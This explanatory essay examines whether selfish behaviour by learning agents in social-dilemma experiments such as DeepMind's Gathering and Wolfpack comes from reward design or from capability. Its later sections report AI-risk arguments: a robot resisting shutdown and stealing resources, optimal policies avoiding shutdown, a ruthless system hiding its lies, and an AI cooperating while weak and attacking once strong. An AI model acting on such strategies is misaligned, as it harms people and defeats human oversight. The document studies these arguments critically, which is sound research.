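# Whether defection in social dilemma experiments comes from reward design or from intelligence

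## Social dilemmas and how learning agents are scored

A social dilemma is a situation where each party can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. When researchers put learning agents (programs that improve at a task by trial and error) into such games, the agents often attack each other, use up a shared resource or leave the work to the rest of the group. This behaviour could come from the reward the designers chose, the agents' intelligence, or the way the agents learned and the other agents they learned alongside.

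If defection comes from reward design, designers can get different behaviour by scoring agents differently, but if it comes from intelligence, we should expect agents to treat each other worse as they improve.

### One prisoner's dilemma

In the simplest social dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (act in the way that serves both) or defect (take a private gain at the other's expense). If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, uses a version with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. In each cell below, the row player's payoff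 comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 3 points and defecting yields 4. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Defecting is better either way, so a player who cares only about its own points doesn't have to predict what the other will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. But if both players follow it, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

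With these payoffs, a player who switches from cooperation to defection always gains 1 point and lowers the other player's score by 3 (from 3 to 0, or from 4 to 1). Much of the dispute is about whether the defector's own score ever reflects that loss.

More generally, Leibo and colleagues count a two-player game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when T > R, P > S or both. The condition 2R > T + S ensures that the players can't do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other. The last two inequalities correspond to different reasons for defecting, which game theorists call greed and fear. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures greed as T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss avoided by not cooperating with a defector. Both terms refer only to differences between payoffs and not to feelings.

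The prisoner's dilemma has both. Two other standard games, again with the numbers from Leibo and colleagues, have one each:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The number of times an agent defects is weak evidence that it is ruthless, because the likely reasons for defecting differ between games. In Stag Hunt, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, and a player does better by defecting only if it expects the other to cooperate less than half the time. Defecting there is evidence that the player expected little cooperation, but it is little evidence that the player would exploit a cooperator. In Chicken, a player does better by defecting only if the other will probably cooperate, so defection looks much more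 like exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear both favor defecting, so a single defection can't show which one motivated it.

### Learning, patience and repetition

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. It ends up with a policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. If defecting brings more reward, the agent will tend to learn to defect without anyone programming it to.

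Rewards arrive over time, so the designer also has to say how much later ones count. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that does this: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, and the agent learns to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

A higher discount factor makes an agent more patient. At 0.99, the default setting of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, compared with less than 0.003% at 0.9.

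Patience matters because players who meet again can respond to what happened last time. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row. The players did not settle on constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash, commenting on the draft, pointed to the players' inability to reason backwards through a hundred moves. In the last round, there are no later rounds to consider, so both players defect. Nothing in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so both defect there too, and so on back to the start. People have therefore suspected since about the time the game was invented that better reasoners would cooperate less.

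That argument works only if the players know which round is last. If they don't, patient players can sustain cooperation. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Defecting against it earns 1 extra point now, but tit for tat defects in the next round, so the first player gets 3 fewer points in that round whatever that player does. Cooperation is therefore the better reply whenever $3\gamma > 1$, that is, whenever the discount factor is above one third. Foresight doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because cooperating with a player who always defects loses a point per round.

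### From a matrix to a grid

In a matrix game, cooperating and defecting are single moves that any player can make. The experiments that started the dispute used small video games instead. Leibo and colleagues placed two agents on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent saw only the part of the grid around it and chose one of eight actions (moving, turning, standing still or firing a beam) at each of 1,000 steps. In one of their games, Gathering, the agents collect apples and can use the beam to temporarily remove the other agent from play.

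In such a game, "defect" describes a whole policy rather than a single action, and policies can defect to different degrees. The experimenter therefore has to choose a measure, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and a cutoff. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, add that players can see part of what the others are doing and react before the others have finished carrying out a strategy.

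To check whether a grid game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues derived a payoff matrix from it. They took policies that had become aggressive under one set of conditions and policies that had stayed peaceful under another, paired them in every combination, and averaged the scores for each pairing. These averages are R, S, T and P, and the game is a social dilemma if they satisfy the same inequalities as before.

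However, the recovered matrix omits how hard each policy is to learn. On a grid, an agent must learn how to carry out a strategy as well as which strategy earns more reward, and one of the two policies may be much harder to learn than the other. An agent that never attacks may simply aim badly. Capability enters the problem only through this difficulty, because a player of any ability can defect in the one-move matrix.

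### What an experimenter can vary

Experimenters can change how they score the agents, how capable the agents are, and how and with whom the agents learn.

Under individual reward, each agent's training signal counts only that agent's own results. Under team reward, it counts the results of all agents equally. In the prisoner's dilemma above, team reward would give each player the sum of both players' points. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 6 to each player, a lone defection 4, and mutual defection 2, so cooperating would beat defecting by 2 points whatever the other player did. The moves and the game's own points are unchanged, but the agents no longer face a dilemma, because the 3 points the other player loses from a defection now count against the defector too.

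Reward schemes can also fall between purely individual and fully shared reward. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports experiments that divided 30 agents into teams of equal size, from 30 teams of one (purely individual reward) to one team of 30. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, at the two higher levels of benefit from cooperation, every arrangement except the teams of one earned about as much as the single team of 30. Another intermediate scheme is reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and the rest is divided among the others.

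Team reward has its own drawback. Du and colleagues explain that an agent can't tell from a single shared reward whose action produced it, so it may learn to idle while its teammates do the work. A group trained on team reward can therefore perform badly even when the training signal gives agents no selfish incentive, and a low group score doesn't by itself show that the agents defected.

Language models complicate the matter further because the points described in their prompts are game payoffs, not the signal used to train them.

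Capability is much harder to define, because these experiments have no single measure of "intelligence". Leibo and colleagues varied the number of units in the agents' neural networks and, separately, the discount factor. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) varied the number of reasoning steps a language model takes before it chooses, and also compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used Chatbot Arena Elo, a rating of general chat ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models by size, reasoning ability and generation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of past rounds a model sees, from 0 to 80.

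These measures probably don't all capture the same thing, and some arguably don't measure ability at all. The discount factor is part of what the agent is trying to maximise, so raising it changes the agent's goal as well as its foresight. A longer history gives a model more information rather than more skill. Two language models with different ratings usually differ in their training too, so a gap in how much they cooperate could come from either ability or training.

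A related problem is telling an agent that won't help from one that can't. Yadav and colleagues addressed this in a game where agents need information that others hold and lose nothing by sharing it (so it isn't a social dilemma). In one condition, software made all the requests, so any remaining shortfall had to come from agents failing to send what others had asked for. In another, software answered every request, so any remaining shortfall came from agents failing to ask or to finish the task.

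The grid experiments usually use independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of a fixed environment. The others are also learning, so the environment keeps changing for no reason the agent can see. An independent learner can discover that attacking increases its immediate reward, but it doesn't consider that its attacks train the other agent to attack back. Learning-aware agents are designed to take this effect into account.

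*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a public summary of the grid experiments, suggests thinking of the trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. The technical paper is more careful. It describes the independence assumption as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning. On that description, defection among independent learners might reflect too little intelligence as easily as too much.

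A change of co-player can reverse which policy is best for an agent, even if the agent's reward and ability stay the same. For an agent with individual reward and a discount factor of 0.9 in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, always cooperating against tit for tat is worth 30 points, while always defecting is worth only 13. Against a player who always defects, always cooperating is worth 0 points and always defecting is worth 10.

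So an experiment can help settle the dispute only if it changes one of these things and keeps the others fixed. If a large network on individual reward defects more than a small one on team reward, the comparison doesn't show whether size or scoring made the difference. A single condition is even less informative, because every proposed explanation is consistent with selfishly scored agents defecting. Leibo and colleagues trained self-interested independent learners throughout, so their comparisons can show what a larger network does under that scoring and way of learning, but not what it would do under team reward.

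## The Gathering and Wolfpack experiments

The dispute starts with the grid experiments that Leibo and colleagues ran at DeepMind, using two games called Gathering and Wolfpack. They wanted to know what social behaviour appears when every agent follows the same simple learning rule, not to build agents that cooperate. They also wanted to know how that behaviour changes with the game and the agent.

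### The learning rule

Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the agent's view of the grid and outputs one number for each action. The number $Q(s,a)$ estimates how much discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in view $s$ and then keeps choosing the actions with the highest estimates. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is very small by current standards. The view covered 15 squares ahead of the agent and 10 to either side.

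When action $a$ brings reward $r$ and leads to a new view $s'$, the rule moves the old estimate a small step, of size $\alpha$, towards what the agent has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate. It equals the agent's own latest reward $r$, plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The rule doesn't include the other agent's score, so harming the other agent affects learning only if it changes the rewards the first agent collects.

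During training, agents took either the action with the highest estimated value or a random action, which kept them trying alternatives. The share of random actions fell from 100% at the start to 10%. With eight actions available, an agent at that final rate still fired its beam at random about once every 80 steps. Agents also stored past steps, 100,000 by default, and trained on samples of them, with new steps replacing old ones.

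### Gathering

In Gathering, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line in the direction they face, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. Neither agent gains or loses points from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the rival is gone.

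Leibo and colleagues treated frequent firing as defection and measured it as the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents were in play. This measure counts shots rather than hits, so an agent that fires constantly and misses still scores as aggressive.

The Gathering experiments varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. Agents trained for 40 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 episodes, and learned to fire the tagging beam more often when apples were scarcer or removal times were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

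A rough calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an attack takes 10 steps, during which the attacker collects nothing, and then removes the rival for 25 steps. If apples are scarce enough for one agent to collect them all, two peaceful agents get about half each. The attacker gives up its half for 10 steps and then gains the rival's half for 25 steps, so it ends up with more apples. If removal lasted only 5 steps, it would end up with fewer. And if apples grow back faster than two agents can pick them, the attacker loses 10 steps of collecting and gains nothing from the rival's absence.

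Later papers often leave out these conditions. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), for example, summarises the 2017 result by saying that independent agents "converge to defection". But the same networks with the same individual rewards learned much less aggressive policies when apples were plentiful. Individual rewards led to attacks only when attacking increased an agent's reward and the agent was able to learn how to do it.

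### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase a third (the prey). When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward. A wolf that makes the capture alone gets $r_{\text{lone}}$. If both are inside the radius, each gets the larger $r_{\text{team}}$. The idea is that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can guard it.

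In Wolfpack, cooperation means hunting together, and the measure of defection is 2 minus the average number of wolves per capture. It equals 0 if every capture is joint and 1 if every capture is solitary. Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the group bonus, $r_{\text{team}}/r_{\text{lone}}$. Raising either led to more wolves per capture.

The agents found two ways to cooperate. In some cases the wolves first found each other and then hunted as a pair. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner to arrive before capturing it.

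The effect of the bonus is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the effect of the radius, because a larger bonus changes only the reward for a joint capture. A larger radius counts more distant wolves as taking part in a capture, so the measure would show more cooperation even if the wolves moved exactly as before.

### What the payoff matrices showed

Leibo and colleagues derived the payoff matrices for Gathering by taking cooperators from training runs with plentiful apples and short removal times, and defectors from runs with scarce apples and long removal times. For Wolfpack, they took cooperators from runs with a large radius and bonus, and defectors from runs with a small radius and bonus.

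Each combination of apple scarcity and removal time in Gathering had its own payoff matrix. Some settings weren't social dilemmas, because mutual cooperation didn't yield more than mutual defection or because there was neither greed nor fear. Most of the settings that did qualify were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear came from the risk of being the only peaceful agent. Two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got that time, so it did worse than if it had fought back.

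Wolfpack produced all three of the standard games (prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt), depending on the radius and the bonus.

A matrix of this kind describes the incentives between two pools of policies that the researchers selected. It doesn't rule out that another policy, such as one that fires only after the rival has fired, would do better than both. It also leaves out how hard each policy is to learn, which the experiments on the agents suggest matters a lot.

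### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues next changed three properties of the agents. The table shows how each change affected defection, meaning beam use in Gathering and solitary captures in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agent | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of experience | Less defection | Less defection |
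| Larger network | More defection | Less defection |

**Patience.** Their explanation for Gathering is that the attacker spends time aiming now in order to collect more apples once the rival has gone. In the illustration above, where an attack takes 10 steps and removes the rival for 25, the discounted gain is about twice the loss at a discount factor of 0.99, but only about half the loss at 0.9. Equally skilled agents can therefore gain or lose from the same attack, depending on how patient they are.

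This makes the patience result weak evidence about intelligence. And when apples were extremely plentiful, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because one agent couldn't have collected them all.

The Wolfpack result is harder to understand. Patient wolves hunted together less, though one might expect them to do so more, since waiting for a partner also means giving up something now for a larger reward later. Leibo and colleagues offer a reason only for the Gathering result.

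**Experience.** The larger store held 1 million steps of experience instead of 100,000. Agents used it only for training, so they couldn't consult it during play to recall what a rival had just done. Leibo and colleagues suggest that it gave each agent more examples of the other's behaviour. They argue that these examples helped agents in Gathering to evade the beam more than to aim it, and gave the wolves in Wolfpack more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

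If learning from more data counts as a form of capability, this result goes against the view that more capable agents defect more. But Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* that stored experience goes out of date as the other agent learns, which can impede training. A store ten times as large keeps old experience for longer, so it might have reduced attacks partly by making agents slower to learn how to attack, rather than by making them better at dodging.

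People usually cite the network size result when they connect intelligence with aggression. In Gathering, agents with larger networks fired more than those with smaller ones at every level of apple scarcity. In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks made fewer solitary captures.

Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour was to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit the rival it has to track a moving target and aim the beam. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase the prey without considering its partner, but to hunt together it has to adjust its movements to its partner's. Defection was therefore the harder behaviour in Gathering and cooperation the harder one in Wolfpack, and in both games agents with larger networks did more of the harder behaviour.

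The Gathering measure counts shots rather than hits, so poor aim alone can't explain why small networks fired less. Poor aim more likely reduced firing by affecting what the agents learned. An agent that usually misses gets little benefit from firing, so its estimates of the beam's value stay low and it goes back to collecting apples.

In their public summary for DeepMind, Leibo and colleagues concluded that a greater capacity for complex strategies "may yield either more or less cooperation", depending on the situation. Bloomberg News' *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* (2017) reported on both games but introduced the apple result with the words "rather chillingly".

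Difficulty is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes in two games that differ in many ways, then proposed difficulty to explain the pattern they found. A direct test would keep the payoffs of Gathering the same and make aiming trivial, for example with a beam that hits any rival in view. If difficulty is the reason, small networks should then attack about as often as large ones. If large networks still attacked much more, that would be evidence against the explanation.

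It is also unclear how far the result extends to much more capable agents. Peaceful gathering is easy to learn, but gathering as efficiently as possible is not, because, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, two agents may waste time going for the same apple. A recent experiment suggests that the difference in efficiency can be large. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write programs to control ten agents in a bigger version of Gathering. A simple hand-written program that sent each agent to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples per step across the whole group. The best program written by the language models averaged 4.59.

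When the feedback between drafts included measures such as equality and sustainability, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never used the beam. When the feedback contained only the average reward, the programs included elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. One program controlled all ten agents and was scored on their average reward, so this did not test selfish agents. But it does show that sophisticated cooperation is possible in Gathering too, and a network with 32 units per layer may have been too small to find it. It also shows that firing isn't always evidence of greed, because no agent gains privately from an attack when the score is shared.

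### Scoring, memory and the beam

Changing how fast apples grow back or how long a tagged agent stays out of the game affects how much an agent gains by attacking, but every agent in Gathering still learned only from the apples it collected itself.

Wang and colleagues did change the scoring in a version of Gathering. They trained agents on

$$r_i' = r_i + w\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $r_j$ is the other agent's, and $w$ is the weight on the other's reward. They used agents trained with $w = 0$ as their standard defectors and agents trained with $w = 0.5$ as their standard cooperators. Counting the other agent's apples at half value was enough to produce a distinctly more cooperative policy. They did not vary network size, however, so nobody learned from this whether the effect of size survives the change in scoring.

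The Wolfpack experiments varied the group bonus, which is part of the reward, so the finding that a larger bonus led to more joint hunting is a finding about reward design. Even when the bonus is low, a wolf near the capture is rewarded along with the wolf that made it. The larger networks that cooperated more were therefore learning in a game that already linked the two agents' rewards. Gathering and Wolfpack differ in both their reward structure and the difficulty of each behaviour, and either difference could explain why network size had opposite effects in the two games.

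The agents' lack of memory is another serious limitation. They chose each action from the current view alone, so they couldn't play tit for tat, which requires knowing what the other player did last time. An agent in Gathering couldn't tell whether its rival had shot at it 50 steps earlier. Leibo told Bloomberg News that without short-term memory, the agents could make no inferences about each other's intent.

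This may also explain why patience reduced cooperation here, although it can support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a defector can expect retaliation in later rounds. Agents that can't remember an attack can't easily retaliate for it, so the main effect of patience is to give more weight to the delayed gain from removing a rival.

Agents can reciprocate in Gathering if they have a record of their rival's behavior. Wang and colleagues built agents that used the last 50 steps to estimate how cooperative the rival was, and then behaved slightly more cooperatively than that. Two such agents reached full cooperation even when both started by defecting. Because the researchers wrote the reciprocating rule themselves, this doesn't show that selfish learners with memory would discover it, but the aggression of the 2017 agents still can't be taken as typical of agents with memory.

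Deep Q-networks belong to a class of algorithms that researchers consider a leading theory of how animals form habits. Leibo and colleagues therefore say that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" and not the part that comes from deliberation. This limits both readings of the network-size result, because neither the larger nor the smaller networks reasoned about what the other agent would do.

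Finally, the designers gave the agents a beam to attack with. Agents can't learn to attack without an action for it, so the frequency of attacks depends partly on which actions the designers included. Removing the beam would not have removed the agents' selfishness, though.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put a larger group of agents, each scored only on its own apples, into another apple game. The agents' networks were the same default size as before. Apples in this game grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch stripped bare doesn't recover until the next episode. Agents can fire a beam that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. At first the agents found no benefit in the beam and learned not to use it. They also became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply.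 At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random at the start of training.

The agents then learned to tag each other when apples were scarce, and as training continued they also did it when apples were more plentiful. This left fewer agents in play at any moment, so the apples lasted and the group's harvest recovered to slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues ran the same experiment with the beam disabled, the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. They could not attack each other, but their selfish scoring led them to overharvest. If cooperation in that game were measured by how few beam shots the agents fired, the most destructive phase of training would have counted as the most cooperative.

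## The case that capable optimisers turn to cold strategies

Leibo and colleagues gave no points for hitting a rival in Gathering, but their agents learned to do it anyway. People who expect capable AI systems to be ruthless see this as the experiment's main lesson. A cold strategy harms others or withholds help whenever this benefits the agent, giving no weight to how they fare. The agents developed such a strategy without having it built in, because harm was useful and they could learn to do it.

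The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An optimiser picks actions by how much they advance its objective.
2. Some of those actions harm others, because the others hold resources it could use or might get in its way.
3. Unless the objective counts that harm as a cost, the optimiser has no reason to avoid it.
4. Harmful actions can be hard to find or carry out, so a weak optimiser may leave others alone only because it hasn't found a way to profit from hurting them.
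5. A more capable optimiser finds more of these actions, so it does more harm.

If the claim about weak optimisers is right, peaceful behaviour is poor evidence of a peaceful agent. When a small network never attacks because it can't aim, we can infer little about what a larger network with the same reward would do. The agents in Perolat and colleagues' experiment started using the beam only later in training, so they would have looked peaceful if the experiment had stopped early.

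### From a chess robot to superintelligence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made a general version of this argument in a March 2008 talk, long before the grid experiments. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

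The argument applies to goals other than chess. A robot can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, and more energy and matter help with almost every goal. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Removing a rival for the same resources is an obvious candidate. As Omohundro puts it, "you do not particularly a priori care about who you hurt" in getting resources.

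The words "a priori" limit the claim, because Omohundro thinks that designers can make a system care about people. He ends by calling for systems that include human values as well as intelligence, but he doesn't expect systems to acquire those values by accident. In *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, Omohundro (2013) writes that "most simple utility functions will cause harmful behavior", where a utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are.

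He also argues that greater intelligence should make agents more like single-minded optimisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. An AI system that can modify itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies, and would end up maximising a single utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of arguments that optimisation must produce agents of this kind. Even if it does, a consistent agent need not be cold. A player in the prisoner's dilemma who wants to maximise the sum of both players' points is consistent and always cooperates.

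The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more recent version of this case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He starts from the fact that an AI able to run companies for years or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. He thinks that in practice it can find actions that work in only two ways, by imitating skilled humans or by searching for actions that will achieve its objective. Search algorithms of this kind are designed to "find actions that maximize an objective, by any means available", so he expects them to be ruthless by default, turning "it's bad to lie", for example, into "it's bad to get caught lying".

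Byrnes exempts today's language models because he thinks they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating humans, most of whom aren't ruthless. A commenter on his post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training. Byrnes also says evolution made humans less ruthless by giving them social instincts. So his claim is about what a certain kind of algorithm does when nobody has worked out how to make it care about others. He declines to say whether ruthlessness is inherent to intelligence.

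If he is right, the small networks in Gathering are in one respect better evidence about superintelligence than a modern chatbot, because they learned all their behaviour from reward.

*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2023) argues that current work on artificial empathy promotes "sociopathic behaviors" because it concentrates on understanding emotions or acting empathetically and leaves out feeling. It proposes AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic. This fits the case for cold strategies in one way, since an agent that understands its rivals better might just get better at beating them. But Christov-Moore and colleagues are criticising how designers build empathy, not claiming that agents become colder as they become more capable. They also give no reason to think that a less intelligent robot without feelings would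 be any kinder.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They define the power an agent has in a state $s$ as its average ability to collect reward from there, across many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

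$R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state that it can never leave has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

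Turner and colleagues base their argument about optimal agents on counting. Suppose an agent wants the highest average reward in the long run and has to choose a state to stay in forever. Going left leads to one final state, such as being shut down, and going right leads to a choice of two. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways. The highest reward is on the right in four of them, so going right is best for most assignments. They prove similar results for much more complicated environments, and conclude that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

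The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that can see the whole state, and an exactly optimal policy, though later theorems relax some of these assumptions. They also require a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, with every shuffle counted equally.

Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, though. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a theorem that leaves out designers' choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

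Seeking more power isn't always optimal either. In one environment they describe, the agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3. When rewards are independent and random, moving to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

For social dilemmas, a bigger limitation is that the theorems don't cover harm to other agents. An agent can keep its options open without firing at anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power from others.

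An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad summarises, is closer to this case. It divides the universe into regions and has a superintelligent agent move resources between them to maximise its total utility. The agent will drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources are useful elsewhere. It doesn't need to be hostile to the people who live there, but it does this only because the model gives it no concern for them.

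Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection about motives in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. That something is useful to an agent doesn't mean the agent will pursue it by any means. The Gathering agents had no such values to weigh against attacking, since their only reward came from apples. We therefore can't infer from the experiment what an agent with several goals would have done.

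Tarsney is more sympathetic. He concludes that the claim about power contains "an element of truth" but may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. He thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Agents in Gathering have no such chance, because a tagged rival always returns to the game.

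### How the press read the network-size result

Leibo and colleagues had themselves suggested a link with intelligence when they wrote that the number of units in a network could be interpreted as the agents' cognitive capacity. In 2017, ZME Science reported that better networks made the agents more aggressive however scarce the apples were. It said the results made Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything, including people, into paper clips seem less far-fetched. TechRadar's *Google's latest AI tests show computers are just as selfish as humans* mentioned that the researchers had tried networks of different sizes but did not say what difference the size made. A later IFLScience article described the larger networks as "perhaps more intelligent" and more likely to attack.

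Some of these outlets did cover Wolfpack. ZME Science reported that greater capacity had the opposite effect there, and IFLScience wrote that the more complex agents learned to cooperate faster. ZME Science left out the researchers' explanation that larger networks did more of whichever behaviour was harder to learn. IFLScience reported that cooperation was easier to learn in Gathering than in Wolfpack, but didn't connect this to network size. Without that connection, the Gathering result looks like a finding about intelligence and the Wolfpack result looks like an exception to it.

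ZME Science also remarked that nobody had taught the agents greed. The designers did not teach them to fire, but they did decide to score each agent only on its own apples.

### What is left after Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, larger networks hunt together more, so capability doesn't lead to harm as a general rule, even among these very simple agents. The defensible claim is that more capable agents are better at finding whatever behaviour is rewarded.

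This could still mean more harm overall, since harm is profitable in many situations. But if the harmful behaviour is easy, weak agents will already have found it, so more capability should increase harm mainly where harm is both profitable and difficult. The behaviour that took skill was aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues point out that other situations vary in the same way, since blocking a rival's path requires coordination, but so does standing aside to let a partner through a narrow corridor. We can't tell from two small games how often harm is both profitable and difficult.

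There is a better argument for a tendency toward harm, which has to do with the chance of winning. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposes that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on what an AI system expects from cooperating, compared with what it expects from successful and failed aggression. Suppose cooperation is worth $C$ to the agent, a successful attack $W$ and a failed attack $F$, with $W > C > F$. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, attacking pays when

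$$pW + (1-p)F > C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C-F}{W-F}$$

With $W = 10$, $C = 5$ and $F = 0$, the agent should attack once its chance of success is above one half. An agent could therefore cooperate while it is weak and attack when it becomes strong, without any change in its goals, so its good behaviour while weak would not guarantee good behaviour later.

However, capability can also change the other numbers. If capable agents can achieve more together, $C$ rises, and if their rivals improve as well, $p$ may not rise. Shulman suggests that if reliably safe systems prove infeasible, developers could reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. In the example, if cooperation already gave the agent 9 of the 10 points it could win, attacking would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 90%.

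People who expect cold strategies can accept all of this and still deny that Wolfpack is a counterexample, because a cold agent also cooperates when doing so earns it more reward. The wolves hunted together less when the bonus for it was smaller. Those who hold this view worry that capable optimisers will stop cooperating once the incentive is gone.

In the comments on his post, Byrnes goes further and argues that a ruthless agent can copy any kind strategy that works, so an agent that is kind for its own sake has no advantage over it. Training that rewards results would then probably favour the ruthless agent, and at best would favour neither. One objection is that evolution also selected for results, yet produced people who feel love and curiosity. Byrnes replies that evolution had no way to build in a ruthless drive for descendants, and that humans aren't good enough at long-term planning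 to act on one effectively.

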